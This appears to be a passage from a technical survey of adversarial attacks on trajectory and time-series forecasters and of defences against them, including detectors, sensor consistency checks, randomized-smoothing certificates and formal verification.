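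Repair worked worst on rare events. It normally reduced the error in the history by 61.8% and made the forecast noticeably worse for 2.1% of repaired histories, but for rare events it reduced the error by only 29.4% and made 9.7% of forecasts worse. The system is therefore less reliable in conditions such as an unusual heatwave, when operators may need forecasts most.

Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the detector's logic, but neither of their attacks is designed to evade the detector. Evasion can make a large difference, as the alarm-limited attacks on Spacetime show. Even after adversarial training and with the rebuilding detector in place, one of these attacks raised the error from 46.36 to 224.86 without setting off an alarm.

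The detector that compares readings with earlier forecasts limited the error to 107.87. It gave two or three false alarms a year, compared with four or five a month for the rebuilding detector. It also did better on the total error that an attacker can cause unnoticed, which matters more to an operator than the error per unit of attack size. Anand and Pappas prefer the rebuilding detector because its error per unit of attack size is lower.

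### Checking readings against each other

Zhang and colleagues proposed a detector for altered trajectories that smooths only the histories it flags. Cao and colleagues compared this with smoothing every history, using the full-size AgentFormer and attacks limited to 0.5 m. Selective smoothing lowered the error on unaltered histories from 2.40 m to 2.08 m, but it did not make the forecasts more robust. The error under attack was 4.45 m, compared with 4.43 m when every history was smoothed.

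A check based on physics can do more if a second sensor measures the same movement. Let $x_t$ be a pedestrian's recorded position and $v_t$ the average velocity over the next time step $\Delta t$, measured by a different sensor. The two records are consistent if

$$\|x_{t+1}-x_t-v_t\,\Delta t\|_2\le\tau,$$

where $\tau$ allows for measurement error.

Without this check, an attacker who can shift positions by 0.1 m can move the earlier two-position rule's forecast by 2.5 m. With it, if $\tau$ is 0.02 m and the velocity measurement is exact, the errors in the last two positions can differ by at most 0.02 m, so the forecast can move by at most 0.1 + 12 × 0.02 = 0.34 m.

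Unlike smoothing, the check does not delay the response to a real turn, because the position and the measured velocity change together. It also accepts the history of someone who deliberately walks or drives differently, since that history is true. It fails if the attacker can falsify both sensors' readings so that they agree.

A similar check works for electricity records. A customer's meter readings multiplied by 1.16 may look normal on their own, but they will no longer match those from a separate meter on the supply line.

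In the audit stage of Shi and colleagues' system, a language model compares logs from many devices in a simulated power grid to find signs of an attack, and it has to cite specific entries as evidence. It found 14 of 18 attacks and raised 5 false alarms in 180 normal periods. But it found only two of the four attacks closest to adversarial examples, which gradually falsified measurements on their way to the control centre. These numbers are too small to give a reliable detection rate.

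### A minimum test for defences

A trial of a defence for a sequence model should include at least five things:

1. A perturbation set based on what an attacker can do. Sensor noise, vehicle dynamics or an alarm threshold can justify its size. Researchers should also say whether the attacker falsifies the data or really moves differently. If the movement is real, they have to show that the recorded future is still possible or work out a new one.

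2. An attack aimed at the whole defence. If $f$ is the forecaster, $r$ the repair step, $g$ the detector's score, $\tau$ its alarm threshold and $S$ the perturbation set, the attacker should look for
$$\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f(r(x+\delta)),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(x+\delta)\le\tau .$$
The search should include attacks without gradients, such as scaling.

3. Random noise from the same perturbation set. If noise does nearly as much harm as the attack, the forecaster has a general problem with noisy data, and a defence designed only for worst-case changes may be the wrong remedy.

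4. A simple forecaster on the same altered histories, such as a rule that repeats the last value or continues the last movement, to show how much of the harm comes from ordinary extrapolation.

5. The clean error next to the attacked error, for both the defended and the undefended model. Both models should have the same data and training time. The clean test should report sharp turns, sudden rises in demand and other real changes separately, because a defence can gain robustness by ignoring them.

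## Smoothing and certified guarantees for sequence models

A defence that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against a better one. A certificate rules this out by proving that no change to the input below a stated size can push the output past a stated limit. Certificates for large forecasting networks usually come from randomized smoothing, which runs the model on many noisy copies of the input history and combines the results.

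### From noisy copies to a radius

Take a yes-or-no question about a forecast, such as whether the pedestrian will step onto the road. A smoothed model answers it in three steps:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the history.
2. Run the forecaster on the noisy history and record "yes" or "no".
3. Repeat this many times and return the more frequent answer.

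Suppose the model outputs "yes" for a noisy copy with probability $p$, which is above one half. An attacker then changes the history by $\delta$, which has L2 length $r$. The noisy copies now come from a Gaussian cloud of the same shape whose centre has moved by $r$. If $r$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the probability of "yes" can't change much.

The share falls fastest if a flat boundary separates the "yes" histories from the "no" histories and the attacker moves straight towards it. In that direction the cloud has standard deviation $\sigma$, so a boundary with a share $p$ of the cloud on the "yes" side lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the centre. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The attack brings the boundary closer by $r$, which gives

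$$p(x+\delta)\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac r\sigma\right).$$

"Yes" therefore remains the more frequent answer for every change shorter than the certified radius

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.4$ m and $p=0.99$, the normal quantile is 2.33 and $R$ is 0.93 m; with $p=0.9$, $R$ falls to 0.51 m. The proof does not depend on the network's size, weights or gradients, so hidden gradients cannot distort the result. But it applies to the smoothed model, not the original.

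In practice, we have to estimate $p$ from a finite number of copies. If all 1,000 copies give "yes", we can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/1000}$, or 0.993. The certified radius then cannot exceed about $2.46\sigma$, however robust the model is.

### The cost of many coordinates

The radius $R$ limits the L2 length of a change. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over $d$ numbers, each can move by $R/\sqrt d$. A radius of 0.93 m therefore covers 0.23 m per coordinate for a pedestrian's 16 numbers, while the same radius covers only 0.017 per coordinate for an input of 3,072 numbers.

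An L-infinity limit lets the attacker change every coordinate by the full allowance, so $R/\sqrt d$ is the largest such limit that the certificate covers. No proof based only on $p$ and Gaussian noise could raise this limit, because if the flat boundary is perpendicular to the diagonal, a shift of slightly more than $R/\sqrt d$ in every coordinate crosses it.

Stronger noise increases the certified radius but destroys information. If each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 8/255, the usual limit, the whole change can have an L2 length of up to 1.74. Certifying that length with $p=0.99$ requires noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 on pixel values between 0 and 1, which hides much of the image. The problem is milder for a short path with 16 coordinates, because converting the L2 radius to a limit on each coordinate divides it by 4, rather than by 55 as for a CIFAR-10 image.

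That advantage shrinks when the forecaster also takes the paths of other people as input. For 20 people with 16 coordinates each, a radius of 0.93 m covers a change of only 0.05 m per coordinate if all of them change equally.

### Certificates that need the true future

*TrajRS* applies this method to four pedestrian predictors: Trajectron++, AgentFormer, MID and MemoNet. Its yes-or-no test is whether the average displacement error (ADE) stays within a safety threshold. Its looser definition of robustness requires only the best predicted path to pass, while its stricter one requires every path to pass.

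The main test used the looser definition on 500 histories from each dataset, with 10,000 noisy copies per history. The table gives the error of the best of 20 paths on ETH/UCY, a collection of pedestrian recordings.

| Model | Unsmoothed | $\sigma=0.1$ m | $\sigma=0.4$ m | $\sigma=1.0$ m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.29 m | 0.28 m | 0.27 m | 0.26 m |
| AgentFormer | 0.28 m | 0.14 m | 0.26 m | 0.41 m |
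| MID | 0.27 m | 0.21 m | 0.21 m | 0.21 m |
| MemoNet | 0.21 m | 0.23 m | 0.39 m | 0.59 m |

At the strongest noise, MemoNet's error nearly triples, while Trajectron++ and MID are more accurate than without smoothing. Their improvement is surprising because a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s moves only 0.56 m between recorded positions, so noise of 1 m should hide most of that movement.

The gains probably come partly from how the smoothed models choose their paths. An unsmoothed model draws 20 paths and is scored on the best one. The smoothed version pools the paths from all the noisy copies, sorts them into 20 clusters and takes a typical path from each. These 20 paths may cover the possible futures more evenly. *TrajRS* also attributes the gains to clustering. A fair test of how much accuracy smoothing loses would cluster the unsmoothed model's paths in the same way.

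The robustness result is stronger. At every radius the certificates cover, the smoothed models' certified share of safe forecasts was higher than the original models' share under PGD attack, which is an upper bound on the share that would stay safe under the worst attack.

However, a 2 m threshold makes "safe" a weak requirement, since the unsmoothed models' usual error is between 0.21 and 0.29 m. Suppose a pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s and the forecast direction is wrong by 30 degrees. After 4.8 s the predicted position is 3.5 m from the true one, but the ADE is 1.9 m, so the forecast counts as safe. An error of 3.5 m could place a pedestrian on the pavement when they are actually in a vehicle's lane.

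The calculation also compares every forecast with the path the pedestrian later took. A vehicle cannot compute the certificate while driving because this path is not yet known. The certificate is useful for evaluating a model on recorded data before deployment.

Even on recorded data, the proof covers smaller changes than the definitions allow. The definitions allow an attacker to change each person's history by up to $r$, but the theorem limits the combined change to all the histories to $r$. If 20 people's histories each change by $r$, the combined change is $r\sqrt{20}$. A certified radius of 0.73 m therefore covers only 0.16 m per person if all 20 histories change by the same amount.

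The theorem also guarantees only that at least half of the noisy copies still give a safe result. The algorithm returns typical paths from the pooled forecasts, and near the edge of the radius such a path could come from one of the unsafe results. A safety guarantee for the returned path would need an additional proof.

The published results for the stricter definition cover one pedestrian from ETH/UCY and one from a drone dataset. The table gives the certified radii for the ETH/UCY pedestrian, with $\sigma=0.3$ m and 1,000 noisy copies.

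| Model | Threshold 2 m | Threshold 3 m | Threshold 4 m | Threshold 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m |
| MID | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m |
| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 m | 0.48 m | 0.70 m |
| MemoNet | none | 0.17 m | 0.38 m | 0.56 m |

The repeated 0.73 m comes from the limited number of samples. If all 1,000 copies are safe, the largest possible radius is $2.46\times0.3$, or 0.74 m. A two-sided confidence interval lowers this maximum to 0.73 m, which matches the table. We therefore can't tell whether Trajectron++ or MID is more robust here, or whether a looser threshold helps either of them. With 10,000 copies, the maximum would rise to about 0.95 m.

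AgentFormer and MemoNet receive no certificate at 2 m. This may be because they predict very different possible paths, rather than because small changes to the input disturb them. *TrajRS* notes that the stricter definition is poorly suited to diverse forecasts.

### Bounds around the forecast

*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, by Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, bounds how far a forecast can move when its input is perturbed. A vehicle can compute this certificate while driving, unlike a bound on the forecast's distance from the truth. Their preferred version takes the median of each predicted coordinate over noisy copies of the input.

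The same formula gives the bounds. Let $\sigma$ be 0.2 m and the certified radius 0.1 m. Of the noisy copies, 69% put a coordinate below its 69th percentile, and $0.2\times\Phi^{-1}(0.69)$ is 0.1. After any change shorter than 0.1 m, at least half of the copies therefore still lie below that value, so the new median does too. By symmetry, the new median also stays above the old 31st percentile. In general,

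$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)}(x)\;\le\;\tilde f(x+\delta)\;\le\;q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(x),$$

where $q_u(x)$ is the value below which a share $u$ of the noisy forecasts lie, and $\tilde f$ is their median.

Averaging the forecasts instead gives much wider bounds. Bahari and colleagues suggest that this is because the average is more sensitive to extreme forecasts. Another reason is that bounding an average requires a limit on the possible outputs. If a coordinate can lie between −10 m and 10 m and its average is 0, the same noise and radius give bounds of ±3.8 m, even if nearly all the noisy forecasts lie close to 0.

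The 2024 version of the work reports these errors for the final position, 4.8 s ahead. The last column gives the share of scenes in which another person is inside the certified bounds.

| Model | Error, unsmoothed | Error, smoothed | Certified worst error | Possible collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 57% |

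Smoothing reduces accuracy only slightly here, but the certificates cover only small changes. The radius of 0.1 m applies to all nine recorded positions together, so an attacker who moves them equally can shift each by 0.033 m. The attacks on vehicle predictors allowed shifts of 0.25 to 1 m per position. Even at the 0.1 m radius, a planner that had to stay clear of the certified bounds would face a possible collision in about half of the scenes, compared with about 10% for the smoothed forecasts themselves.

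Filtering the noise out of each copy before it reaches the predictor tightens the bounds. For EqMotion with a final error of 1.2 m, the filter reduced the average half-width of the final bounds from 1.20 m to 0.78 m. The 2025 version replaces this filter with a small diffusion network trained on ordinary paths. In that version, Bahari and colleagues also attacked the unsmoothed EqMotion with changes of up to 0.1 m, which raised its final error from 1.12 m to 1.73 m. The certified worst error of the smoothed model was 1.87 m.

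The smoothed model has a known limit on its worst-case error, but these two numbers do not show that smoothing reduced that error. A stronger attack might or might not push the unsmoothed model's error beyond 1.87 m.

Tight bounds may also prevent the model from responding as much as a real turn requires. By the earlier factor of 13, a real deviation of 0.1 m in the last step should move the forecast by 1.3 m, but bounds of about 0.8 m do not allow that. The model may still do well on average, because most deviations of 0.1 m are probably measurement noise or ordinary swaying.

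The published algorithm also falls short of a strict guarantee because it treats percentiles estimated from 100 noisy copies as exact. To be 99.9% confident that a bound lies above the true 69th percentile, the algorithm would have to use about the 84th of the 100 sorted values. This correction would require wider bounds or more copies. Processing 100 copies took less than 0.1 s on one graphics processor, so speed is not a serious obstacle.

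### Smoothing a probability distribution

Yoon and colleagues smooth forecasters that output a whole distribution, by drawing one possible future from each noisy copy of the history. For a small change in the history, they prove that the Wasserstein distance between the old and new forecasts grows by at most

$$\frac1\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(G(r))\big)\,dr$$

per unit of L2 change. Here $G$ is the cumulative distribution function of the smoothed forecast, and $\varphi$ is the standard normal density.

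If the smoothed forecast is normal with standard deviation $s$, the integral equals $s$ and the bound is $s/\sigma$. For example, a forecast of daily sales with a standard deviation of 20 units, smoothed with noise of standard deviation 5 units, can move by at most about 4 units for each unit of change in the history. The guarantee is weaker for uncertain forecasts. Increasing $\sigma$ strengthens it only if $s$ grows by a smaller proportion.

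This bound doesn't require the true future either, but it describes the response to very small changes. The main experiments measure accuracy under attack, not the size of the guarantee. In these, which test the forecaster DeepAR, smoothing mostly helped against medium and large attacks and sometimes slightly increased the error under small ones.

Training on noisy histories worked better. It generally gave a clear improvement at every attack size and tended to improve forecasts on clean data. Combining it with smoothing was often best against large attacks. Although training with noise brought most of the practical gain, it gives no certificate without smoothing.

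*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) extends smoothing to forecasters that take several series as input. Adding series adds coordinates, which reduces the allowed change per reading. Ten series of 96 readings contain 960 numbers, so if all of them change equally, each can change by about a thirtieth of the L2 radius.

### Smoothing without a certificate

Schumann and colleagues tested smoothing purely as a practical defence for vehicle predictors, averaging the forecasts from 20 noisy copies of the input. They added noise either to the recorded positions or to the car's controls, such as its acceleration. Noise in the controls produces smoother, more realistic paths than noise in the positions. They set the strength of the control noise so that the resulting position error roughly matched $\sigma$.

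The table gives the average displacement error (ADE) of Trajectron++ on the roundabout dataset rounD. "Retrained" means the researchers also trained the model on noisy histories.

| Smoothing | No attack | Limit 0.25 m | Limit 1.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.116 m | 4.989 m | 6.335 m |
| Positions, $\sigma=0.25$ m | 0.341 m | 1.405 m | 2.708 m |
| Controls, $\sigma=0.25$ m | 0.533 m | 2.822 m | 4.880 m |
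| Controls, $\sigma=1.0$ m | 0.793 m | 10.604 m | 10.088 m |
| Controls, $\sigma=0.25$ m, retrained | 0.376 m | 0.487 m | 1.104 m |

The best setting reduces the error under the smallest attack by 90%, but it more than triples the error on clean histories. It therefore lowers the average error only when an attacker alters more than about 5% of histories. It may still be the better choice for planning when attacks are rarer, because one error of 5 m can be far more dangerous than many of 0.4 m. With strong control noise and no retraining, smoothing doubles the error under attack.

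Retraining made a large difference, but the experiment did not include a retrained model without smoothing. Much of the gain may therefore come from training with noise, as it did for DeepAR.

Control noise of 0.25 m without retraining worked well for ADAPT on both datasets. On rounD, it lowered the clean error from 0.537 m to 0.494 m and the error at a limit of 0.25 m from 0.655 m to 0.541 m. On L-GAP's left turns, it reduced the error at a limit of 1 m from 2.952 m to 1.428 m with almost no change in clean error. Position noise of 1 m raised ADAPT's clean error on L-GAP from 1.169 m to 6.576 m.

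The significance of these gains depends on whether the attacks targeted the smoothed model or only the underlying network. Schumann and colleagues write that the attack maximises the error of "the prediction model", but they don't specify whether that includes the smoothing. If the attacker optimised against the unsmoothed network, the averaging may have helped only because the attacker ignored it. An attacker who knows about the noise can account for it by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the input.

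The published errors don't clearly show whether the attack targeted the smoothed model. With position noise of 1 m, ADAPT's error on L-GAP fell from 6.576 m without an attack to 5.716 m under the largest one, which should not happen if the attack successfully searched for the smoothed model's worst case. But the error of 10.604 m for Trajectron++ is more than twice the unsmoothed model's error, which is easier to explain if the attack did target the smoothed model. The gains are promising but unconfirmed until someone repeats the test with an attack that clearly includes the noise.

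A useful certificate would be hard to obtain at these settings. If an attacker shifts eight positions by 0.25 m each, the total L2 change is 0.71 m, or 2.8 times the smallest noise level. The bounds on a median would then be roughly the 0.2nd and 99.8th percentiles of the noisy forecasts, and 20 copies are too few to estimate these.

### Checking a model without smoothing it

Smoothing changes the forecaster before certifying it, whereas *TrajPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examines the original model around one recorded scene. The method draws random histories in which each coordinate differs from the recorded one by at most 0.03 m, runs the model on them and measures the ADE. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the error from the history, with a margin $\lambda$ just large enough to cover every sample. The formula's largest predicted error within the 0.03 m limit, plus $\lambda$,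 must be below 1 m.

The number of samples needed is

$$K\ge\frac2\varepsilon\left(\ln\frac1\eta+2T(N+1)+1\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of recorded positions and $N$ the number of neighbours. With $\varepsilon=\eta=0.01$, this is about 4,300 samples for one pedestrian with eight positions and about 65,000 for a scene with 20 people. We can then be 99% confident that the formula and its margin hold for at least 99% of random histories within the limit.

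The remaining 1% is a serious gap for deliberate attacks. If a harmful change has to push all 16 coordinates in particular directions by at least half of the limit, only about one random history in four billion does so. The sampling guarantee does not cover such a rare region, so one has to trust that the linear formula still holds there.

Some evidence supports that trust. On Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, PGD found no harmful change in any scene that the method had approved. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found forecasts above the 1 m threshold in 13 of 15 scenes for AgentFormer but only two for MemoNet. PGD found a harmful change in only a few of AgentFormer's 13 scenes.

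Some of these failures may come from random sampling rather than the changed histories. The predictors draw random paths, and over thousands of samples a draw can exceed 1 m even if the history stays the same. Repeating the test with unchanged histories would separate the two effects.

### Lipschitz bounds and formal verification

A Lipschitz bound gives a guarantee for every history at once, without sampling, and is easy to calculate for a simple rule. Extrapolating the last two positions 12 steps ahead magnifies an L2 change in the history by at most $\sqrt{13^2+12^2}$, or 17.7, while fitting a line through eight positions magnifies it by at most 2.4. An L2 change of 0.1 m can therefore move the two-position forecast by up to 1.77 m and the eight-position forecast by up to 0.24 m.

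Designers can limit the Lipschitz constant of each layer of a neural forecaster during training. Yoon and colleagues noted in 2022 that such methods had worked only for networks of moderate size. A single global limit also has to be loose enough to allow the sharpest real turn, such as the last-step turn that required a factor of 13. Smoothed bounds can instead be wide near a possible turn and narrow elsewhere.

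Formal verification analyses the network's calculations directly. One approach uses a solver to search for an allowed input that makes the network break a stated rule. Another, abstract interpretation, passes a whole range of inputs through the network to compute a range that must contain every output. Zhang, Xu and colleagues consider both difficult to apply to current trajectory predictors, which are large and produce random outputs.

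Repeated forecasting can make such ranges too wide to be useful, just as multiplying the worst cases of single steps overestimates sensitivity. If we carry only the range of each position through 12 steps of the two-position rule, an uncertainty of ±0.1 m grows to ±4,732 m, although the true maximum is ±2.5 m. A verifier for sequence models must track the errors that successive positions share, or analyse the whole forecast as one function.
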